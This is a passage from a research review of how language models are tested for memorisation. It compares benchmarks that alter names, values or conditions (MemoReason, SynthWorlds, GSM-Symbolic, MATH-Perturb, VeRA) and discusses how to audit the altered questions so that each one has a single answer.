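Faulty texts could explain some of the errors. The replacement process may sometimes produce a passage in which the expected answer is ambiguous or wrong, and people who review only the original text may not notice. But Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got only 39 of the same 1,000 questions wrong. If every model gets a faulty question wrong, no more than about 39 can be faulty, so at least half of GPT-OSS-120B's errors must have another cause. GPT-OSS-120B may have confused unfamiliar names with one another or copied them inaccurately.

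A benchmark of this kind needs copying questions to help show how much of a model's drop is specific to reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B lost 8.0 points on reasoning and 7.8 on copying, so little of its reasoning drop may be specific to reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning and 3.1 on copying, so more of its drop may be.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

When models are given the full text, SynthWorlds finds that real names don't help or even lower scores, while MemoReason finds that they help every model. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. With invented names, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9.2 points higher on SynthWorlds but 3.4 points lower across all questions on MemoReason.

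The difficulty of the reasoning doesn't explain the gap either. A SynthWorlds question requires the model to look up two to four facts in a row, but MemoReason finds a gap even when the model needs only one.

The two benchmarks' results might differ because of their prompts. SynthWorlds prompts the model to reason step by step in writing, while MemoReason requires a one-line answer. Some of the MemoReason models can reason privately before they answer, but the main experiment set the GPT-OSS models to low effort. If more reasoning helped models cope with unfamiliar names, the gap should shrink as effort rises. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, and the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons before answering, was more accurate than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on both versions of the reasoning questions but had a larger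 gap. Extra reasoning therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference between the benchmarks' results.

MemoReason also replaces more than SynthWorlds does, because it gives every number and date a new value instead of moving all the dates by the same amount. An experiment on 400 questions with fixed answers tested names and values separately. Replacing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only the values had no clear effect. Qwen3.5-35B's score fell by 4.5 points with only new values and did not clearly fall with only new names. New values may therefore account for part of the disagreement, but their effect was not consistent across models.

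Two other differences seem more promising as explanations, although neither study tested them.

MemoReason and SynthWorlds differ in where their real texts come from. MemoReason uses Wikipedia passages that the models have probably read many times, so they may remember the passages as well as the facts in them. A language model wrote the SynthWorlds documents from database entries, so even the versions with real names were new to the models when Gu and colleagues tested them. MemoReason's subjects are also famous, whereas many SynthWorlds questions are so obscure that the models seldom answer them from memory. However, Tighidet and colleagues found no sign that OLMo-3-7B-Think had larger gaps on MemoReason documents whose names were more common in its training data, though such a relationship is hard to detect because all 100 subjects are well known.

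The other is scoring. MemoReason uses a language model to accept any answer that means the same as the correct one. SynthWorlds counts overlapping words, so a model that writes "Henry Roscoe" for "Henry Enfield Roscoe" gets 0.8 instead of 1. Real people and places have several names, and a model may use one that isn't in the text, whereas for an invented person it has only the name in the text.

Questions about real names can also have more than one true answer. One SynthWorlds question asks indirectly which conflict the German emperor William I took part in, and the expected answer is the Napoleonic Wars. A model that knows some history could answer with the Franco-Prussian War, which is true but scores badly. Both problems lower scores only for real names, so they could make models appear to do better with invented ones. Rescoring the SynthWorlds answers with MemoReason's method would show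 how much of that advantage remains.

### Invented facts and contradicted beliefs

An invented fact, such as the birthplace of the fictional Derek Veylan, concerns something the model has memorised nothing about. A contradicting fact, such as a document's claim that Ryan Reynolds was born in Oslo, conflicts with something the model has memorised. Memory can't supply the right answer in either case, but with a contradicting fact the model also has to override the memorised answer.

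Older work on entity substitution mostly tested contradictions. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped the known answer in each passage for another real one. In their example, the passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers Germany.

The study included only questions that a model had answered correctly before the swap. Its main model was T5, an early Google language model, trained on real search queries. T5 rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and it gave the old one up to 20% of the time. After training on questions about news articles, it gave the old answer up to 75% of the time. The remaining answers were neither old nor new.

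How often a model falls back on memory depends partly on whether its training rewarded relying on the text. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training data, the original answers fell from 29.5% to 2.6% of all responses that gave either the original or the swapped answer, on questions from the training set. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports similarly low figures, under 3.6% and 8.5% on two datasets, for a model trained to read several passages at once.

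Longpre and colleagues also tested models that can only copy a phrase from the passage. These models almost never gave the old answer, since the swap had removed it from the text, but they still got wrong at least 15% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. MemoReason's copying questions show a similar loss with much newer models. Some of the loss may come from the edited text, since human graders also did worse on it, picking out the expected answer in 82% of the swapped passages compared with 91% of the originals.

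In one MemoReason experiment, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only a random selection of the names and values in each document, which mixed invented facts with ones that contradict real-world knowledge. A half-replaced text about the Apollo programme might keep a real astronaut's name but give the wrong mission. A fully replaced text contradicts much less of that knowledge, because hardly anything familiar is left in it.

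Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose to about half, then partly recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 95.7% with no replacements to 91.9% with 80% replaced, and scored 92.3% with everything replaced. Six of the seven models in this experiment recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points from their lowest score, and the seventh hardly changed. These recoveries are small, and the researchers don't show that they are statistically significant.

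If unfamiliarity were the only problem, a half-replaced text should lower the models' scores less than a fully replaced one. It lowered them about as much, or slightly more, which is what one would expect if contradictions add a difficulty of their own. A tester who wants to remove the help of memory, without also testing whether the model can override it, should therefore replace everything and use invented names rather than other real ones.

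### Belief effects in logic problems

Logic problems allow a cleaner comparison, because the form of an argument can stay the same while its content is believable, unbelievable or meaningless. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave all three kinds of problem to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. The meaningless versions use made-up words, which serve the same purpose as invented names.

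On the easiest task, content made no detectable difference to accuracy. The task is to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". Both people and models usually chose the second, although it is false in the real world.

Content mattered much more for syllogisms, where the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. One example is the argument that all students read, that some people who read also write essays, and that some students therefore write essays. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the readers who write essays might not be students. Both people and models tended to accept such arguments because the conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they rejected the argument more often, and for most of them the answer also depended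 more on the logic. With made-up words, they leaned only slightly towards calling an argument valid.

Contradicting a model's beliefs can therefore raise its score as well as lower it. An unbelievable conclusion makes a model more likely to answer "invalid", which is wrong if the argument is valid but right if it isn't.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, even though the prompt told the models to reason only from the premises. But the comparison uses only problems in which the conclusion follows from the premises. A model that says "no" to anything unbelievable will do badly on those problems and well on the omitted ones, where the conclusion doesn't follow. The 14-point gap therefore measures a bias towards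 believable conclusions more than a general loss of reasoning ability.

The gap also varied widely. It averaged 27 points on one set of syllogisms. On CounterLogic, the researchers' own benchmark, it was about 6 points for basic problems with an "if–then" statement, and adding steps to the argument did not widen it much. But it exceeded 30 points for two forms of argument that involve negation, such as "A or B; not A; therefore B". Longer reasoning thus seems to be less of a problem than having to deny something the model treats as true.

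Joishy and colleagues halved the average gap, to 7 points, by first asking the model whether a statement was true in the real world and then giving it the logic problem. Putting both requests in a single prompt did not help. This suggests that much of the original gap came from a conflict that the models could resolve once they had identified it. The same method should help little with questions about Derek Veylan, because the model has memorised nothing about him that could conflict with the question.

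## The case for new values and small changes of condition

Building an invented world takes thousands of documents, and a new rule may require a skill that the model has had little training in. A tester can avoid both problems by changing only a number or a phrase in an existing benchmark question.

New values and small changes of condition make the two versions of a task easier to match, because the topic, most of the wording and often the number of steps stay the same. The default version already exists, usually in the benchmark whose scores the tester wants to check, and a program can often compute the altered version's answer, as with number bases. The altered version is also an ordinary problem that could have appeared in the same exam, so it has no strange premise for the model to misread or reject.

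Small edits change either a problem's values or its conditions. Suppose a problem asks when two cars will meet if they drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart. Changing the distance to 450 km keeps the same calculation, so it mainly tests whether the model has memorised the problem. If the cars instead drive away from each other, the usual calculation no longer applies, so the edit mainly tests whether the model uses a memorised procedure without checking that it fits.

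### New numbers, same calculation

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) popularised the first kind of edit, new values, in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In each template, they marked the names and numbers that could vary, gave each a range, and added conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. The original values had to satisfy these conditions and produce the original answer.

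Most of the 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, did worse on the new versions, but by very different amounts. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. GPT-4o's result did not fit this claim well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 models. They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones.

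Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide a more convincing example in *MATH-Perturb*, which uses harder problems. They edited 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. The benchmark's training set, which developers may use to train models, supplied 164 of them, and its test set supplied 115. MetaMath-13B, an open model, solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% after edits that kept the method and mostly just changed the numbers. On the test problems, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the edited versions. The model had evidently memorised many of the training problems and could solve few that it had not memorised.

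### How VeRA produces new versions

People wrote all of those edits by hand, which is slow and expensive for competition problems. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, had a language model, GPT-5, do the work. Their simplest example is "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?" For each problem, GPT-5 writes three things:

- A template, which is the question with gaps in it: someone has *n* apples and gives *k* to someone else.
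- A generator, a program that fills the gaps. It picks two different names and two whole numbers with 0 < *k* < *n* < 100.
- An answer program, which checks that the values obey these limits and returns *n* − *k*.

If the generator picks 40 and 13, the new question is how many of 40 apples remain after somebody gives away 13, and the answer program returns 27. Before using a set of programs, VeRA runs the answer program on the original values. In this example it must return 3, and if it doesn't, GPT-5 tries again.

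GPT-5 does not have to solve the new problems, because ordinary code computes their answers. Writing the programs cost about $100 for all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and about $11 for each competition problem. Experts checked the new versions of the competition problems and found no errors. The method failed on 11 of the 100 hardest problems. GPT-5 produced no acceptable programs for these in 20 attempts, so the altered set repeats the original versions.

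### Results for sixteen models

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition whose problems are often used to test models. Beyond-AIME is less widely used, and its problems are at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. Each model answered every problem five times, and the table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

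| Benchmark | Original problems | Original score | Score with new values | Change in points | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

On the original problems, the models score about 5 points higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. With new values, the scores for the two years are within 2 points of each other, as one would expect if the models had memorised the older problems better.

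The drops also differ greatly between models. On AIME 2024, MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, while a chat version of GPT-5.1 lost less than 3. GLM-4.6 was joint fourth on the original problems but twelfth on the new ones, so anyone choosing a model by its published AIME score could be misled. GPT-5.1's score at high reasoning effort fell from 92.0% to 75.3% on AIME 2024 but only from 88.7% to 88.3% on AIME 2025.

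### Control benchmarks and edit size

These drops might instead have occurred because the rewriting made the problems harder or less clear, which would lower scores whether or not models had memorised anything. GSM8K and Beyond-AIME help to test this as *control benchmarks*, which go through the same rewriting but on which memory should make little difference. GSM8K has circulated widely, but current models can solve its problems without remembering them. Beyond-AIME is hard but has circulated much less, so models have had less chance to memorise its problems.

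Scores on these two benchmarks barely changed, but they should have fallen too if the rewriting regularly garbled questions or produced wrong answers. Subtracting the change on Beyond-AIME from the change on AIME 2024 leaves a drop of 13.2 points that the rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain.

Beyond-AIME is the more useful control, because GSM8K is so easy for these models that they could probably handle somewhat harder versions without losing points. GSM8K scores also do not stay the same under every kind of rewriting. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which also changes the meaning of the questions, reports significantly lower scores for 11 of 14 models, although some of the drops are only 1 or 2 points. A control therefore has to go through the same rewriting as the benchmark it checks.

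Cheng and colleagues also checked whether scores fell further on AIME 2024 because its problems had been changed more. They gave each new version a score from 0 to 1 that averages how much the numbers changed and how much of the text changed. The mean was 0.28 for AIME 2024 and 0.30 for AIME 2025, so heavier editing can't explain the larger drop. Using GPT-5 to write the new versions doesn't explain it either, because the drop was also larger on AIME 2024 when Gemini 3 Pro wrote them (12.8 points, against 6.9 on AIME 2025) and when Claude Opus 4.6 did (15.1 against 6.3).

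Edits of the same size can still add different amounts of difficulty. In one AIME 2024 problem, the corners of an octagon are coloured at random in two colours, and the task is to find a probability. An altered version uses a twelve-sided polygon, which requires the same reasoning in principle but has 4,096 possible colourings instead of 256. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but made a mistake on the altered version when counting cases with five corners of one colour. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as the model reusing the structure of a familiar solution. They may be right, but a model that had never seen the octagon problem could easily make the same mistake in the longer count.

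A more convincing example takes a problem about placing chips on a 5×5 grid and changes the grid to 1×2. DeepSeek V3.2 solved the original but treated the new grid as 2×2, as if it still had to be square. The new grid has only two cells, so extra counting can't explain the error.

The comparison with Beyond-AIME controls for added difficulty only if new values make Beyond-AIME problems harder by about as much as they do AIME problems. That is plausible but uncertain, especially since the comparison of edit sizes covers only the two AIME years. Cheng and colleagues propose a better test that rewrites problems published after every model's training data ends. If familiarity explains the drop in scores, new values should not lower scores on those problems.

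### Thirty problems

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the entire drop amounts to about four problems. Cheng and colleagues calculated their 95% interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points from the differences between the 16 models. It indicates how much the average drop might vary with other models of this sort on the same problems, but is little guide to the drop on other problems.

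The drop in scores across all 16 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 60 altered problems. If a handful of those were unusually hard, all the scores would tend to fall together.

A confidence interval that accounts for variation between problems could be much wider. If, for example, the drop had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, the interval for AIME 2024 would run from about 3 to 25 points, and the one for AIME 2025 would include zero. The versions by Gemini and Claude make it less likely that a few unlucky draws caused the result, but they are based on the same 30 problems.

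An earlier study, *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025), gives some support, although its headline figures are hard to compare. Its authors turned AIME and other competition problems into templates by hand. They report that scores fell on average by 59% of their original value on AIME 2024 and by 73% on AIME 2025, the reverse of VeRA's order. But their preferred scoring credits a problem only if the model solves every version of it, up to five. A model that had memorised nothing and had an independent 80% chance on each of five versions would solve all five only 33% of the time.

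This rule has a large effect. On AMC23, an easier competition set, the small model Light-R1-7B scored 78.6% on the original problems. It scored 54.9% when it had to solve every version, but averaged 75.8% over the versions. The average is the fairer comparison with the original score, and is less than 3 points lower.

### Changing a condition

A model that has memorised a procedure can still use it when only the values change. In another AIME 2024 problem, the circle through the corners of a triangle *ABC* has radius *R* = 13, and the circle inscribed in the triangle has radius *r* = 6. The task is to find *AB* × *AC*, given a condition on the positions of the circles' centres. The answer is 468. The product is 6*Rr* for every triangle that meets the condition, so changing the radii to *R* = 14 and *r* = 5 changes the answer to 420.

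A model that has memorised "the answer is 6*Rr*" from a published solution can solve every version with new values without knowing why the formula holds, so it will show no gap. To find out whether the model relies on the formula blindly, the tester has to change the condition about the centres.

For each of their 279 problems, Huang and colleagues wrote one version that the original method still solves and a second in which it fails. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The chance that the three sit next to one another is 10 in 120, or 1/12. In the second version, the three present in a particular order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. Only 20 of the 720 possible ordered selections meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated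 the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four of the 18 models. All four are now old.

| Model | Original | Edited, same method | Edited, method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

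Three versions of each problem make the result easier to interpret. The two edited versions differ from the original text by similar amounts, so changed wording alone doesn't explain o1-mini's 16-point drop on the version that needs a different method. A tester who used only the same-method edits would have concluded that o1-mini had no weakness here.

But Huang and colleagues designed the second set of edits to require more advanced skills, so those edits also make the problems harder. To separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty, they read 20 of each model's errors. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. If the 40% holds for all of o1-mini's errors, memory accounts for roughly 8 points of its 16-point drop. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 errors.

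Counting default answers would have missed most of the errors, because for all but three models, fewer than 10% of them matched the original problem's answer. A memorised method applied to an altered problem often gives a number that is wrong for both versions.

Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on altered problems that still needed the same method. On those that needed a new one, models solved some problems they had missed before but failed others they had solved, and most gained less than 5 points overall. A familiar solution can evidently mislead a model even when the altered problem is in the same prompt.

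### Easy problems with a changed condition

A problem can be changed to require a different method without becoming harder for a person. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents 215 pairs of mostly elementary puzzles in Chinese, 158 of them in text and the rest with images. The two cars come from this set. They meet after about 2.3 hours if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, but they never meet if they drive in opposite directions.

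Yan and colleagues required the puzzle writers to keep the wording of the altered puzzles as similar as possible while changing the solution completely. The writers couldn't change only the numbers, because models already coped well with that. That models cope well with changed numbers fits VeRA's finding on GSM8K but not on AIME.

On the text puzzles, OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% on the originals to 30% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. The average drop across all models was 52 points. Yan and colleagues had chosen originals that leading models could answer, which raises the scores on the originals somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

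A more serious objection is that a helpful model might take the changed phrase for a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. On the altered puzzles, o1's score rose to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%, so correcting supposed errors accounted for part of o1's difficulty but not most of it.

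The altered set also includes 32 text puzzles with no solution, and no model recognised more than 15% of them as unsolvable. Leaving these out raises o1's score only from 30% to 34%, so they don't explain the drop either. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are not an estimate of how current models would do.

Another way to defeat a memorised solution is to reverse the calculation. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the original answer as a fact and asks for one of the original numbers.

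VeRA can also change the calculation automatically. In the apples example, Alice buys *m* more apples after giving some away, and the answer program returns *n* − *k* + *m*. These changes are meant to make old benchmarks difficult again. Average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 68.7% on 14 problems from AIME 2024, but rose from 31.8% to 44.6% on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, presumably because the changed problems were easier. The original and changed versions therefore make poor matched pairs, since edits that can shift difficulty this far in either direction make a gap in accuracy weak evidence about memory.

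### Drawing new problems after publication

When a published set of altered problems leaks into training data, a tester with a generator can draw another set. The apples generator allows 4,851 pairs of numbers before it varies the names, and producing each new problem only requires running a short program. VeRA derives each draw from the problem's identifier and a running number, so other testers can recreate the same set.

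Redrawing also makes it possible to compare two sets from the same generator, which are better matched than original and altered problems. Competition writers often choose numbers that make the solution neat, and a generator may not, so the altered problems may be harder. Suppose a model scores 90% on a published generated set and 75% on a fresh one. If both sets are large, they should be about equally hard, so the 15-point gap is good evidence that the model has seen the published set.

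The same approach works outside pure mathematics wherever code can compute the answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) store 200 engineering problems about forces in trusses as templates, each with default values and a permitted range for every number. They tested models only on the default values, and the best model scored 97%. If the default problems leaked, the templates could supply new values.

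Drawing new values can't remove any advantage a model has gained from practising on the templates themselves, and developers can use the same generators to produce unlimited training problems. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers who train on such material disclose it and keep some templates out of training. Only these held-out templates test the model on calculations it has not practised in this way, because new values in a training template test whether it can repeat a practised calculation with other numbers.

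## Can the altered version be solved from its text alone?

A model can lose points on an altered version because the question is faulty. If the text leaves out something the solver needs, or allows a second answer that the key doesn't list, the score falls regardless of what the model has memorised, and the gap between the default and altered scores grows.

To be solvable, the altered version must lead to exactly one answer from its text and an agreed set of general knowledge. The default version must meet the same requirement, but faults there are harder to notice because a model that fills in a missing detail with the usual assumption will mostly be right in the default version and wrong in the altered one.

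Faults in the default version can also hide a gap by lowering the default scores. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, and both models missed 28 of them. When the questions had new values, both missed only 10. They treat a question that two such strong models miss as probably faulty. If they are right, the faults made the gap look smaller than it was.

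### The agreed stock of knowledge

No text is enough on its own, because a solver always needs some knowledge that the text doesn't state. In one logic problem, Wu and colleagues told models to assume no other common sense or world knowledge, and asked whether all corgis are plants if all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants. A solver still has to know what "all" means. Tighidet and colleagues told models to use only the document, but many of their questions require subtraction. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that a solver knows these things, but in other tasks people may disagree about what a solver may assume, so it is worth listing the permitted knowledge before writing the questions.

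Following the distinction that Gu and colleagues draw, facts about named people, places and things stay out of the stock, while general knowledge can go in, such as that hospitals have doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent. For tasks in ThonPy, the invented version of Python that numbers items from 1, the stock might be:

- the rules of Python 3.7, except where the text changes them
- whole-number arithmetic, including which numbers are even
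- ordinary English.

The task writer then has to check each piece of assumed background knowledge against the altered premise. The writer of a chess task can normally assume all standard chess knowledge. If the knights and bishops have swapped starting places, the writer can no longer assume that the knights start next to the rooks, but can still assume that they move as usual.

### How a changed premise spreads

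The premise "numbering starts from 1" leaves many details unspecified. For a list holding 7, 8 and 9, the table gives two readings of some common Python expressions, and the rule that Wu and colleagues chose for ThonPy.

| Expression | One reading | Another reading | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item −1 of the list | 9, the last item, as in Python | 8 and 9, everything except the first item, as in R | 9 |
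| The items up to position 2 | 7, stopping before position 2, as Python does | 7 and 8, as in MATLAB and R | 7 |
| range(2), which counts up to 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Entry 1 of a dictionary with 7, 8 and 9 under the labels 0, 1 and 2 | 8, because a label is not a position | 7, the first entry | 8 |
| Item 0 of the list | An error, as in MATLAB | Nothing, as in R | Not stated |

The second readings are plausible, because the prompt mentions MATLAB and R as languages that index from 1, and a solver who knows them might well apply their other conventions too.

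Wu and colleagues settle the first four cases with explicit rules and ten lines of examples. They also state that ThonPy is otherwise identical to Python 3.7, which answers many smaller questions, such as whether the length of the list is still 3. Neither the rules nor the examples cover item 0, so for the task of predicting a program's output they deleted every test case that used item 0. They had already dropped four programs that didn't suit the format, and 150 of the original 164 remained.

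Python programmers often visit every item of a list by looping over a range set by the list's length. In ThonPy, that range for a three-item list is 1 and 2, so the loop misses the last item. This is awkward, but the task is still solvable because a careful reader can work out the behaviour from the rules.

To find the gaps in a premise, the writer has to ask how the changed condition affects everything in the task that depends on it. If the answer can't be worked out from the text or from assumed background knowledge, the writer can add a rule or drop the questions that depend on it.

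### A written solution

The first test is to solve the task on paper, citing a line of the text or an entry in the stock for every step. In one published ThonPy task, a function adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the model has to predict its output for the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 2, 122:

1. The list has six items. (Stock: Python's rule for length.)
2. Counting from 1 in steps of 2 and stopping before 6 gives 1, 3 and 5. (Text: the upper bound of a range is unchanged.)
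3. The items at these positions are 4, 6 and 2. (Text: index *n* means the *n*th item.)
4. All three are even, and they add up to 12. (Stock: arithmetic.)

In ordinary Python, the same positions hold 5, 7 and 122, of which only 122 is even, so the default answer is 122.

If a step has no line to cite, the text is missing a fact or rule. Citing the text line by line also exposes contradictions, and there seems to be one in the companion task, where the model has to write the program itself. The published example asks for a function that adds "the even elements that are at odd indices" and says the result for the list 4, 2, 6, 7 should be 2. That is correct in Python, where the odd indices hold 2 and 7 and only 2 is even. In ThonPy they hold 4 and 6, so a program that follows the description returns 10. This contradicts the sample result, and a program passes only if it returns 2.

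A model could resolve the conflict by following the sample, but it would fail if it applied the new numbering to the whole text, as the premise seems to require. GPT-4's success rate fell by 42 points on the 53 problems that distinguish the two languages, and descriptions like this one may account for some of that drop. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in the task of predicting a program's output by removing the descriptions and giving the functions uninformative names.

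Writing out a solution is much less likely to reveal a second reading. Writers who have one reading in mind will find lines that support it, and may never notice that the same lines support another.

### A program that counts the answers

A solver program can repeat the derivation without slips. It can also look for other answers, but only if it tries every possible answer and counts those that satisfy the stated conditions. A program that only calculates an answer will return one number even if the conditions allow several.

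The card game SET shows why it matters to count the valid answers after changing a rule. Under the usual rules, only one card in the deck completes a set with any two given cards. The altered rule requires exactly two of the three cards to have the same number of symbols. If the marked cards have one and three symbols, or both have two, the third card can have either one or three. For nearly every pair, then, two different cards would complete the set, and the question has a single answer only if just one of them is on the board. A writer who assumed that only one card could work, as in the ordinary game, would have produced some questions with two right answers but only one in the answer key. Wu and colleagues generated boards with exactly one valid set on each.

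A program that solves the task works from a formal version of it, while the model is given the text. If the wording allows two readings and the programmer coded only one, the program will find a unique answer even though the question is ambiguous.

VeRA normally checks that the answer program reproduces the original problem's answer. This check doesn't work when the calculation has changed, so Cheng and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5 judges a proposed answer to the new problem five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly different number. The problem passes if at least four of the judgments are correct.

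A judge that guessed at random would pass a problem about 19% of the time. On 50 problems that people also judged, the rule accepted one bad answer and rejected three good ones. Requiring five correct judgments would have accepted no bad answers but rejected fourteen good ones. On problems derived from the difficult set Beyond-AIME, the judge rejected 44% of the candidates whose programs ran properly.

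### People who have not seen the key

Six auditors with PhD-level backgrounds in science or mathematics then solved the remaining problems from the text alone and compared their answers with the program's. A senior auditor settled disagreements, and the researchers rejected any problem that remained in dispute.

The auditors initially accepted 1,733 of the 2,299 modified problems (75.4%). After repairs and a second audit, 2,187 were usable (95.1%). The table covers the modified problems except for 164 that GPT-5 had picked out as especially hard.

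| Source of the original problems | Modified problems | Accepted at first | Accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second paper | 70 | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| AIME, 1983–2001 | 1,321 | 79.0% | 97.2% |
| Beyond-AIME | 500 | 73.0% | 93.2% |
| AMO-Bench (olympiad problems) | 244 | 63.5% | 88.9% |

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of fault that running the code had missed. Some answer programs mishandled a boundary case involving whole numbers or fractions. Some texts could be read in two ways, but the code computed only one answer. Other problems were trivial because of the values chosen.

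Faults on this scale could produce a large gap between default and altered scores even without memorisation. A perfect solver would score 75% on a set in which a quarter of the keys were wrong. Leaving out the audit would actually have a smaller effect, since trivial problems still have right answers and tend to raise scores.

The auditors found no faults in the 209 problems where only the values or wording had changed, but the true fault rate could still be above zero. If it were 1.4%, a sample of this size would contain no faults about 5% of the time, so Cheng and colleagues give 1.4% as the upper limit. Several problems share an answer program, and counting each program once raises the limit to 2.0%.

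Problems chosen for their difficulty had more faults. For three of the sources, GPT-5 also picked the hardest of up to five candidates. The auditors initially accepted 78.6% of these picks from AIME 2024, 69.0% from Beyond-AIME and 54.0% from AMO-Bench, all lower than the rates in the table. Because a faulty question can easily look like a hard one, a tester who keeps the altered versions that models fail most often will tend to collect faulty questions. This is a good reason to audit after selection rather than before.

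MemoReason, the benchmark that replaces names and values in Wikipedia texts, needed even more human work. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, answers and replacement rules, and 15 people checked them. The whole process took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. The checkers intervened in almost half of the question–answer pairs. An intervention could be minor, so this proportion isn't a fault rate, but it suggests that such drafts are unsafe to use unchecked.

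At least two people independently reviewed each MemoReason template. A further audit found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at that time, and Tighidet and colleagues corrected them. The reviewers could see the drafted answers, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to notice that another is possible. VeRA's audit was stricter because its auditors had to produce their own answers first.

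Even then, solvers can agree with the key by luck. Suppose a question has two readings and 70% of people choose the one in the key. Three independent solvers will all agree with the key about a third of the time, and when they do, the ambiguity will go unnoticed. Solvers should therefore write down any other reading they considered, even if they rejected it.

People should also solve the default versions, since the difference between their scores on the two versions helps show how much the altered text itself lowers performance, as it did in Longpre and colleagues' study of swapped answers.

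### When the solver also wrote the question

If a strong model replaces the human solvers and gets the altered version right, that is reasonable evidence that the question is solvable, provided the model had no part in writing it. The evidence is much weaker if the model helped write the question, because it is likely to fill any gap in the text the same way both times. Its answer will then match the key even though another reader, with only the text, could reasonably reach a different one.

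Before VeRA's problems were audited, a language model checked every question for contradictions and ambiguity, and GPT-5, which wrote the problems, judged the answers. The auditors still found problems whose text could be read in two ways.

The scores are consistent with this. On the original Beyond-AIME problems, GPT-5 came sixth of 16 models, with 68.0%. It came first, with 77.6%, on the modified problems it had written itself, before the audit removed the faulty ones. This was the largest gain of any model, while the average rose only from 58.3% to 58.8%.

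Shared assumptions are one possible explanation. Another is that GPT-5 also filtered the problems, and a filter that keeps answers GPT-5 can recognise as correct will favour problems it can solve. The pattern was weaker on AMO-Bench, where GPT-5 gained 18 points, compared with an average of 11, but two other models gained more. Under either explanation, GPT-5's success overstates how solvable the problems are for other models or people.

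Models can also misjudge answers for reasons unrelated to authorship. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. On average, it accepted about 25 of the 137 wrong answers and rejected about 28 of the 58 right ones. When five copies with different instructions debated each answer, they accepted 3 wrong answers but still rejected 21 right ones. A tester who relied on such a judge would discard many sound questions, especially those whose solutions are hard to check.

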